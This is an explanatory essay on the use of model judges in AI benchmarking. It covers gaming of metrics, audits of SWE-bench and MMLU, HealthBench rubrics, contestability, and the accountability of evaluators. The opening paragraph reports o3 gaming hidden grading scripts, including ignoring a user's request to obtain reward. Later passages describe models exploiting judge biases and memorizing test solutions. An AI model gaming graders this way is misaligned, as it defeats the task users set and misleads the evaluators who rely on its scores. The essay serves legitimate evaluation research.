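Models can exploit fixed metrics too. One version of o3 added useless text processing to its code because a hidden grading script checked for it. Another, asked for an odd number, ignored the request after noticing from other data in the prompt that the grader rewarded even numbers. A program that looks up the expected results will pass every unit test, but a judge that reads the code might detect the lookup.

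A loophole in a fixed rule is usually specific, so an evaluator who finds it can change the rule and rescore the saved outputs. A judge's weaknesses are more diffuse. Feuer and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters that ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard by giving long, didactic and blandly polite answers to everything. No line in the judge's prompt caused this, so an evaluator could not fix it by deleting one.

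Human votes only partly protect against judge bias. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that scores on Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests that have known answers. The human votes correlated with the same collections at 0.68 and 0.65. People seem to reward correct answers more than the judge did, but they evidently reward other things too. Expert panels are better able to notice errors. However, *EuroExec* (2026), an expert-scored benchmark of executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of experts would give different scores and that the original experts become unavailable over time.

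Developers can at least test with a different judge from the one they used in training. Kohli's results suggest that this protects them less than it appears to, since a second model is likely to share many of the first one's errors. A sample of answers marked by experts is a better check, provided it includes answers from every system being compared and the developers did not train on it.

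## Whether a judge's verdict can be challenged

Contestability is the ability of an affected party to challenge a particular score on stated grounds and have it corrected. A developer whose system failed one question, and who thinks that score is wrong, needs this because adjusting a pass rate for known error rates corrects only the average.

Most writing on contestability concerns people who are refused a loan or a benefit. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. Most submitters wanted the same processes for challenging algorithms as for challenging officials, and they emphasized human review. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines the term narrowly, as the ability to have a past decision altered, which is separate from whether anyone should use the algorithm at all.

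Contesting a decision also differs from what researchers call recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains that a person seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and wants to know how to get a better one. A developer who improves a system after a bad score is seeking recourse, while one who argues that the old answer deserved to pass is contesting the score.

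Transparency is not enough to make a verdict open to challenge, because an evaluator can publish the judge's prompt, version and all its verdicts and still ignore every complaint. Explanations can help, but the 2026 definition requires only useful information, such as how uncertain the model was about a decision. Repeatability does not help if the answer key is wrong, because the system will get the same wrong mark every time.

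Administrative law, which covers challenges to government decisions, is a better guide to what a challenge requires. According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), a person needs standing to appeal, and can then request a statement of the facts found, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. Applied to AI evaluation, a working system for challenges has five parts:

- Standing: a rule about who may complain, such as the developer of the system or anyone who relies on the score.
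- Grounds: a stated way in which a score can be wrong.
- Evidence: something that others can check. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* sets the bar for a review at a serious possibility of error, which is lower than proof.
- Someone to decide: preferably not the same judge again. *Designing for Contestation* asks whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision.
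- A remedy: a corrected score, or at least the removal of the faulty question.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented challenge to a fixed metric is the audit that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system under test receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix. It passes if its change satisfies the tests for the fix and doesn't break anything that worked before. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500.

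OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures on the benchmark were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

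The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which was not in the description, so a working solution that used another name failed with an import error. In 26 problems, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, and they checked for all three. The other seven problems had various defects.

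OpenAI had chosen these problems because they were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. If no system could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best system had already scored 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which raised the suspicion that it had seen the solutions in training. In one task, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later releases. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

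The audit was better at finding tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code, because a system usually passes a test that accepts bad code, so the problem never looks hard. METR's project maintainers were looking at this second fault when they rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed this benchmark's tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported on 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro problems that the poster had checked with Claude's help. In one, the original project had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark had copied the project's tests from before the fix, so a correct program would fail them. A commenter who had checked the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable,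 and had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but received no reply.

OpenAI later audited the successor in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

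Fixed metrics gave the critics strong grounds and evidence, because someone with no official role could identify the faulty test and anyone who doubted the claim could run the code. The rest of the process was much weaker. The maintainers did not have to answer the commenter, and OpenAI, which decided what happened to both benchmarks, had its own models scored on them. The remedy was also crude, since an evaluator with saved outputs could have removed the 82 faulty problems and recalculated every score. This would not, however, have solved the problem of memorized solutions.

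### Wrong answers in MMLU

Answer keys have similar faults. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, tracing questions to their original source where they could. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained errors. Some had the wrong option marked as correct, some had several correct options or none, and others were unclear. In one logic question, the key marked a formula with a redundant pair of brackets as correct and the same formula without them as incorrect.

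The worst subject was virology, where 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. Llama 3.1 405B had a published virology score of 57%, which ranked it eighth among the ten models that Gema and colleagues compared. On the 43 sound questions it scored 93%, tied for first. The change in rank matters less than it seems to, because a single question moves a score on this smaller set by more than two points. But the models clearly knew much more virology than their published scores suggested.

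A few disputes were harder to settle. One question was about how much corruption people in Ethiopia saw in their political parties in 2013, and two reputable sources gave conflicting answers. Many law questions were about American law but didn't mention it. In such cases, a critic can show that the question is defective but not that another option is right.

Gema and colleagues published their checked questions as a separate dataset, MMLU-Redux, and at first did not replace the answers in the original key. Tests that used that key could therefore still produce wrong marks after the experts had documented its errors.

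### One failing mark under four kinds of scoring

Suppose a developer disputes a failing mark that their system received for an answer to a statistics question. The evidence needed to prove the mark wrong depends on how the evaluator scored the answer.

If an answer key gives 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a system answers 2.5, the developer can challenge the key by citing a textbook. Textbooks define the median of an even number of values as the mean of the middle two. The evaluator might reply that some software returns the lower of the two, but then the question should have specified that convention.

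Suppose a unit test checks a function that a system wrote to calculate the median. The task description asks for the mean of the two middle values, which is 2.5 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4], but the test expects 2. A developer can challenge the result with only the description, the code and the test result, and anyone can rerun the test.

When a judge grades with a rubric, a developer can challenge its verdict on a specific criterion. For example, the task might be to explain the median to a beginner, with the criterion "states that extreme values affect the median less than the mean". The system writes that a billionaire moving to a village would greatly raise the average income but barely change the middle one, and the judge marks the criterion as not met. The developer can quote that sentence and ask another reader to compare it with the criterion. The reader may insist on a general statement,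 but both sides will know that they disagree about whether an example is enough.

A judge using a holistic score gives the same explanation 4 out of 10, where 6 is a pass, and comments that it is clear but lacks depth. The developer can show that every sentence is true and that beginners understood it. Neither fact contradicts the score, because the instructions did not specify how much depth an explanation for beginners needs or how many points depth is worth.

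| Scoring | What would prove the mark wrong | What may stay in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A reliable source that contradicts the key | Which convention the question assumed |
| Unit test | Code that meets the description but fails the test | What the description implied |
| Rubric criterion | A passage that meets the criterion | Borderline wording, and whether the criterion belongs there |
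| Holistic score | A factual mistake behind the score, or an irrelevant influence on it | How much each quality should count |

Asking the judge to score an answer again would not settle a challenge to its verdict. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one in five holistic ratings differed from the judge's own most frequent rating of the same answer. A different second score would therefore show only that the first was unstable.

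### Errors of law and exercises of discretion

Appeal courts have long treated a trial judge's legal errors differently from choices the law leaves to the judge. If a trial judge misreads a statute, the appeal court substitutes its own reading. It is much more reluctant to interfere with a choice such as the length of a prison sentence within a permitted range.

The High Court of Australia set out a well-known test for the second situation in *House v The King* (1936), an appeal against a sentence. The appellant has to show that the trial judge applied a wrong principle, considered something irrelevant, overlooked something important or mistook the facts, or else that the result is so unreasonable that some such error must have occurred. The appeal does not succeed merely because the appeal judges would have chosen a different sentence.

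A wrong answer key or a faulty unit test resembles an error of law, because a reviewer who correctly applies a standard independent of the scorer can replace the mark. A holistic score is an exercise of discretion. A reviewer who would have given a 7 has no better claim to be right than the judge who gave a 4, so a developer who challenges the score has to find a flaw in how the judge reached it.

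A model judge's verdict is easier to challenge than a human judge's because a developer can rerun the judgment with one detail changed, which an appeal court cannot do with a sentencing hearing. If formatting should not count, for example, the developer can add headings to an answer, leave the content unchanged and have the judge score both versions 50 times. If the average rises from 4 to 6, the headings affected the score when they should not have. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that people can produce what-if explanations of this kind without access to a model's inner workings.

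The experiment still requires access to the judge and the exact prompt, and it tests only influences the developer thinks of. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that the judge reached the 4 badly, not what score the answer deserved.

### Do a judge's reasons explain its score?

Supporters of model judges have a good reply, which is that judges can give reasons for their verdicts. A BLEU score of 0 doesn't show what was wrong with a translation, but a model judge can write a paragraph explaining the problem. If the judge wrongly writes that an answer confused the median with the mean, the developer has found a factual error.

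A BLEU score needs no stated reasons because the arithmetic fully explains it. A judge's stated reasons are useful grounds for challenging its score only if the score depends on them. If the judge would have given a 4 anyway, refuting its reasons achieves nothing. The score can be completely unrelated to the reasons, as when the newer Mistral judge wrote specific reasons for each research proposal but gave nearly all of them the same score.

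*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how well a judge's verdicts follow from its own rubric scores. On Arena-Hard, the judge first rated each answer against the fixed model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion mattered for the subject and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

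If the verdict follows from the five ratings, a formula should be able to predict it from them. For comparison i, let f<sub>i1</sub> to f<sub>i5</sub> be the ratings and o<sub>i</sub> the overall verdict. The simplest formula is

o<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>f<sub>i1</sub> + … + β<sub>5</sub>f<sub>i5</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

The weights β are the ones that fit the judge's verdicts best, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the part of the verdict that the ratings do not predict. The fit is

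R<sup>2</sup> = 1 − Σ(o<sub>i</sub> − ô<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / Σ(o<sub>i</sub> − ō)<sup>2</sup>

where ô<sub>i</sub> is the predicted verdict and ō the average one. A judge that always averaged its five ratings would get an R<sup>2</sup> of 1. A judge whose verdicts had nothing to do with its ratings would get about 0. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, with squares and products of the ratings, and used whichever result was better for the judge.

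| Judge | Share of the variation in verdicts that its ratings do not explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

A developer who got one of DeepSeek's ratings overturned would have little reason to expect the verdict to change. But these figures probably overstate how inconsistent the judges were. The formula uses one set of weights for all questions, while the judges were instructed to adapt the weights to the subject. A judge that gives more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry would look inconsistent even if it followed its instructions.

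The individual ratings were also less distinct than they appeared. When Feuer and colleagues ranked the systems separately by each criterion, most pairs of rankings had a correlation above 0.93. Good systems may be good at most things, but completeness and conciseness usually conflict, so it is suspicious when a judge ranks systems almost identically on both. One explanation is a halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression shapes all five ratings. In that case, even a high R<sup>2</sup> would not show that the ratings had produced the verdict.

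The leaderboard shows none of this. After the usual conversion of verdicts into rankings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the differences between systems. Feuer and colleagues object that the conversion hides the uncertainty. Averaging out the oddities of individual verdicts is reasonable for ranking systems, but it doesn't help a developer who disputes a particular verdict.

The study covers only one benchmark and four judges that are now old, so the best current models may follow their rubrics much more closely. Its method costs little enough to run that an evaluator could apply it to any judge before telling developers to rely on that judge's reasons. A simpler solution is to have a program calculate the overall verdict from the judge's ratings.

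### What HealthBench's rubrics restore

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well chatbots handle conversations about health, works this way. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes it, reports 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. The criteria come from 262 physicians in 60 countries, who wrote them for particular conversations. There are also 34 consensus criteria that several physicians validated and that apply to many conversations, for instance on when to send someone to an emergency department.

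Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. A model grader, GPT-4.1, decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then divides the points earned by the total positive points available. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the same grader on 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It graded each of the 41,180 criteria in a separate request, with a median of 12 criteria per summary.

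Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria:

- +10 for telling the user to call an ambulance
- +4 for asking how long the pain has lasted
- −6 for recommending a prescription drug

The grader finds that the answer met the first and third criteria, so the score is (10 − 6) / 14 = 29%. If the developer can show that the answer only mentioned a drug the user was already taking, the six-point deduction is removed and the score becomes 10 / 14 = 71%. Unlike with the 4 out of 10, the developer can dispute a specific finding and calculate the corrected score.

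How often would such complaints succeed? Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.709. To calculate this, let P be the share of the grader's "met" marks that physicians also marked "met", and R the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the grader found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic, so the model grader was about as good as a physician at predicting another physician's marks.

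*NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, reports a similar, newer check in which four model judges agreed with physicians on 70.5% to 77.8% of 1,013 criteria. The criteria came from only six patient cases, so the figures may not hold more widely. At the best judge's rate, an answer with 12 criteria would receive two or three marks that a physician would dispute. It is therefore useful to be able to challenge marks one by one, but someone would have to review a great many challenges.

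Rubrics do less to make a verdict open to challenge when the complaint is about the rubric itself. An answer earns nothing for a quality that no criterion mentions, and a developer who thinks that asking about the pain deserves eight points rather than four cannot prove it. The physicians chose that value at their discretion. Their choice is at least visible and applies to every system, and others can calculate how the scores would change without it. *Does the Citation Matter?*, for example, recalculated its scores after removing the criteria on referring users to medical care.

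The wording of many criteria also leaves room for judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the consensus criteria, and a majority of the models labeled about 70% of them normative, meaning that they call for an evaluation rather than a check of facts or steps. The models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain. A judge that must decide whether an answer is "appropriately" cautious still has some of the discretion that the rubric was supposed to remove.

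### When more than one mark is right

A developer could ask a physician to review the grader's mark, but the outcome might depend on which physician. In 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed, physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Nearly all cases had only two physicians, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them.

Replacing harsh physicians with lenient ones would barely reduce disagreement, since differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the information was complete but the medical question itself was uncertain. Benchmark makers could therefore prevent some disputes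 by describing patients more fully, but most would remain, because the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

Even a single expert may consider two different ratings of the same item correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or when the instructions do not fully define what to rate. For example, a comment may be toxic if meant seriously but harmless as a joke between friends. Most evaluators require raters to pick one option, which the paper calls forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

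Forced choice discards information that an appeal would need. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 40 call it harmless. These votes could come from two very different groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 60 | 20 |
| Accept only "harmless" | 40 | 0 |
| Accept both, and split evenly when they must choose | 0 | 80 |
| Forced-choice votes for "toxic" | 60 | 60 |
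| Raters who accept "toxic" | 60 | 100 |
| Raters who accept "harmless" | 40 | 80 |

Sixty people in the first group, but only 20 in the second, would say a judge was wrong to answer "harmless". Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced-choice votes unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several options seem right.

The way agreement with human raters is measured affects which judge an evaluator selects. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse in later use than those chosen with response sets. In a preprint by Guerdan and colleagues with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on a toxicity task under forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked second to last. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first.

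These results depend on an assumption about how people would have responded, because the existing datasets contained only their forced-choice votes. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets by varying the chance that a rater who had picked one option would also have accepted the other, within the range they observed in the models. The usual method did worse as this chance increased, but its size for real raters remains unknown.

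Response sets would also give appeals a standard much like the one courts use to review discretionary decisions. A reviewer could overturn a judge's mark if almost every expert considered it unreasonable. If experts would accept both the judge's mark and the challenger's, neither side can prove the other wrong, and the evaluator needs a rule for such cases. Guerdan and colleagues would leave that rule to whoever uses the scores. A company that filters comments might treat every doubtful one as toxic, while the people running a benchmark might not count a failing mark if experts would also have accepted a pass.

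Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible to avoid the problem. An evaluator who already has forced-choice votes can instead collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full response sets. This makes it practical to select a better judge, but a developer who disputes a particular mark would still need experts to say which marks they would accept for that answer.

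## Who answers for a model judge's verdict

Correcting a wrong score requires someone who can change it and has a reason to listen. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A minister before parliament and a surgeon before a medical board are both accountable. A company that publishes a long technical report but never has to answer questions about it is transparent but not accountable.

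### Who made the decisions

A model judge cannot answer for its own verdict. It can write a justification, but its stated reasons may have had little to do with the score. It also has no license, salary or reputation to lose. An evaluator can stop using a bad judge, but that prospect doesn't make the judge more careful. A human examiner who marks carelessly may lose the job, and the examination board answers for the marks as well. If a model does the marking, only the board can answer for the marks.

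Whoever made the decisions that shaped the score is the equivalent of the board, and a forum can ask about each of those decisions.

| Decision | What a forum could ask |
|---|---|
| Judge model | Did the evaluator try others, and is this one related to a system in the test? |
| Prompt | Did the wording change after the first results came in? |
| Rubric | Who wrote the criteria and set their weights? |
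| Pass mark | How many systems would still pass if it were slightly higher? |
| Number of runs | Did the evaluator report all of them? |

Several organizations may share these decisions. A customer of Make, the automation service, could have published GPT-4.1's scores without knowing that the judge had changed. Bovens discusses this as "the problem of many hands". One solution is to hold the whole organization that publishes a score responsible for it, much as a company answers for its accounts even if an outside firm kept the books.

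Some evaluators also let a model write the rubric. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes "adaptive rubrics", a feature that creates separate pass-or-fail tests for each case. The platform stores records of each experiment for customers to audit, so people holding an evaluator to account could find out what the criteria were. But perhaps nobody ever decided that they were the right ones. Evaluators who use such a feature should have to defend the tests it creates as if they had written the criteria themselves.

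### Twenty-four scores for one system

Suppose a developer has saved its system's answers to 500 questions and wants one number for an announcement. It has three judges and four prompts to choose from, all of them reasonable. It can also average the results in two ways. If the judge passes 90% of the answers to 400 easy questions and 40% of the answers to 100 hard ones, the average over all questions is 80%, but the average of the two groups is 65%. The number of possible headline scores is

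3 × 4 × 2 = 24

With an answer key, the developer could still choose how to average, but it would have only two scores to choose from.

Trying all 24 would cost about $25 at the price Sunkavalli paid for essay scoring, since the 12 combinations of judge and prompt need 6,000 requests. If the 24 scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will typically be about 4 points above their mean. An equally good competitor that used the first judge it tried would appear about 4 points worse on average.

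This can happen even if the developer is honest. Its engineers might drop one judge because it seems too harsh, then reword a prompt because it led to a low score for an answer they liked. Each change could look like an improvement to the test.

Porter wrote in *Trust in Numbers* that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He was thinking of officials who lacked the authority to rely openly on their own judgment. A decision can be even harder to see in a model judge's score than it was in the Army Corps's calculations. The railroads could find the interest rate in those calculations and ask who had chosen it, but a reader who sees only that a judge gave a system 8.3 out of 10 has no such assumption to question.

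The computer scientist Ben Recht argues in *The Poetics of Bureaucracy* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026) that bureaucracy often obscures the people behind its decisions. He also describes a talk by Abbie Jacobs, who studies measurement, about how words such as "safe" and "high-quality" take on new meaning when researchers, coders and policymakers turn them into measurements. Someone who writes a few lines telling a model judge to label answers "safe" or "unsafe" is also turning a word into a measurement, and has in effect made policy.

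### What Porter's thesis predicts for AI laboratories

Porter's thesis concerns experts who are both distrusted and weak. AI laboratories face distrust because they compete for customers, benefit from good scores, and often use model judges they built to grade their own models. But they are not obviously weak, since they have the staff, computers and model access that an outside examiner would need.

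The thesis therefore predicts that laboratories will behave differently with different audiences. Engineers comparing versions of their own system would use whichever judge they find helpful. Laboratories would use fixed metrics more often when advertising their models' abilities, because rivals and customers can attack the scores. The benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in wide use in 2025 announcements fit this prediction. Laboratories would keep more discretion in safety testing, where outsiders seldom have enough access to dispute a result. If governments threatened to impose rules, laboratories would offer some of their own, as American accountants did when they set up a standards board.

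This pattern also has a simpler explanation. Mathematics and code have answers that a program can check, while nobody can write an answer key for a conversation with a distressed user. A better test of Porter's thesis would be whether laboratories that come under stronger outside pressure give up their choice of judge even for open-ended tasks.

Some published safety results rely on the developer's own model judge. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), the technical document released with the model, describes a test in which a language model with web access looked for factual errors in answers. People independently assessed claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

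The 75% figure is useful to disclose, and OpenAI may well be right about the grader. But OpenAI trained the system, chose the grader, arranged the human check and decided which was right when the grader and the human check disagreed. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports an audit in which Claude models questioned the new model and scored the conversations for behavior such as deception. It also includes results from UK AISI and Apollo Research, outside testers whose work gives readers some evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's judge.

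### What official guidance asks of a judge

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary, voluntary, and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems.

A network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union built on this draft in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is written for outside evaluators and gives specific advice about judges:

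- Decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, because automation favors qualities that a machine can score easily.
- Compare the judge's marks with human ones on a representative sample, and check the judge for bias.
- Use the same judge and rubric for every system in a comparison.
- Record every change to the prompt or rubric, the reason for it and its effect on the results.
- Keep the judge's logs, together with the model versions, providers and settings.

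An evaluator who did all this would leave a forum enough evidence to reconstruct most of the decisions behind a score. The glossary also calls preregistration best practice. If the developer in the earlier example had written down its judge, prompt and averaging method before seeing any results, it would have had one headline score instead of 24.

The guidance has two large gaps. It sets no minimum level of agreement between the judge and people, so an evaluator could follow the guidance, find that the judge is poor, and use it anyway. It also doesn't cover red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These tests make up much of safety testing, where outsiders have the least access.

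European rules come closer to imposing an obligation. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A laboratory would have trouble meeting the reproducibility requirement if a provider had since withdrawn the model that served as the judge.

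### Google's method for auditing judges

Google's advice is more technical. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method that Google outlined in October. The evaluator first has the judge score the same outputs several times to see whether the scores are stable, then compares the judge's decisions with those of experts. Finally, the evaluator uses separate judges for separate criteria and at least two different models.

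For the comparison with experts, Google recommends a measure that corrects for chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected if the judge and the experts each passed the same share of answers as they actually did, but chose them at random. Suppose experts consider 90 of 100 answers safe. The judge passes 88 of those 90 but also 7 of the 10 unsafe ones, so it agrees with the experts on 91 answers. Since the judge passes 95% of answers and the experts pass 90%, they would agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.36, which describes a judge that missed most of the unsafe answers much better than 91% does. *Reliability without Validity* also concludes that raw agreement systematically overstates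 how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

The method could catch many bad judges before they do harm. But it does little for accountability, because the team that chose the judge can also carry out the audit and doesn't have to show anyone the result.

### Who should run public tests

*There is no free benchmark*, a Stanford proposal published in July 2026 by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, argues that the quality of a benchmark depends on who runs it. It focuses on AI for lawyers, a market with little public information about how well products work. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool made things up on 33% of test questions. The company replied that its internal tests showed a 10% error rate. Different questions may explain the gap, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how the company built its test.

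Guha and colleagues consider which organizations could run public tests, and they find a weakness in each candidate. Vendors have money and expertise but benefit from tests that make their products look good. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but they compete with one another and have reason to keep their results private. Academics are more independent but often lack money and access to the products. Regulators have a public mandate but too few technical staff.

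Guha and colleagues propose a solution that depends on the budget. A rich institution could do everything itself, as NIST has done for facial recognition since 1994, using private test data that vendors cannot prepare for. With less money, a consortium could divide the work, with public bodies choosing the tasks, academics designing the procedures and law firms helping to grade. If there is very little money, they suggest grants to test the tools used by people who cannot afford a lawyer.

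They expect lawyers to do most of the grading. In a footnote, they write that automated scoring remains difficult for legal AI and always requires people to evaluate its validity and bias. A model judge could therefore assist such a body but not replace its experts.

NIST has begun a program to test AI models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will start with models that process images as well as text. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on the test or trying out 24 ways of scoring it, as long as NIST also controls the scoring.

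### The auditors due by December 31

Six American AI companies promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor by December 31 to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no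 deadline for finishing their work.

None of these commitments mentions model judges. An auditor might regrade a sample of a laboratory's safety tests or only confirm that the laboratory had graded them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Under Bovens's definition, the accord has a clear actor but only a weak forum. The company hires the auditor, the committee belongs to the company's board, and the published commitments do not specify what happens after a bad report. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those firms have to follow detailed public standards and can lose their licenses. Even so, an auditor inside a laboratory could ask how many judges and prompts the laboratory had tried before publishing a safety score and check the answer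 against the logs, which outsiders cannot do today.

### Judging the judges

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits can go wrong. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not observe everything a hospital did, so they examined its systems for monitoring its own quality, which Power calls "control of control". A hospital could then pass by keeping good records of its procedures, whether or not its patients did well. When an audit missed a scandal, people usually demanded more auditing.

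An audit of a model judge could easily go the same way. The auditor would check that the laboratory had compared the judge with people, kept the logs and used a second model. The judge with a kappa of 0.36 could pass all three checks.

Power's analysis also raises the problem of a regress. If a judge grades the system, something has to check the judge, and something else has to check that. Some recent tools add another layer of checking. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents RAND's tool for testing judges. In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) present their own, which compliance officers and subject experts can use without programming. They want every judge's score to come with measures of its variance and bias, and accountability to be separate from the teams that built the systems. Even with those measures, someone still has to decide how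 much bias is acceptable.

Another approach is to refer difficult cases to a person. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes a system in which several small models score a chatbot's answers against legal requirements such as data protection. The system accepts the result if the standard deviation of their scores is below a set limit; otherwise, a person decides. With a limit of 0.2, for example, a person would review an answer scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, because the standard deviation is about 0.25.

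The rule works only if the judges disagree when they are wrong. Four scores of 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0, so nobody would review the answer even if it broke the law. Kohli's panel was sometimes unanimous and wrong. Dussert has not yet tested the rule but did test four judges on 49 examples. The judges agreed with the reference labels 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement by up to 25 points.

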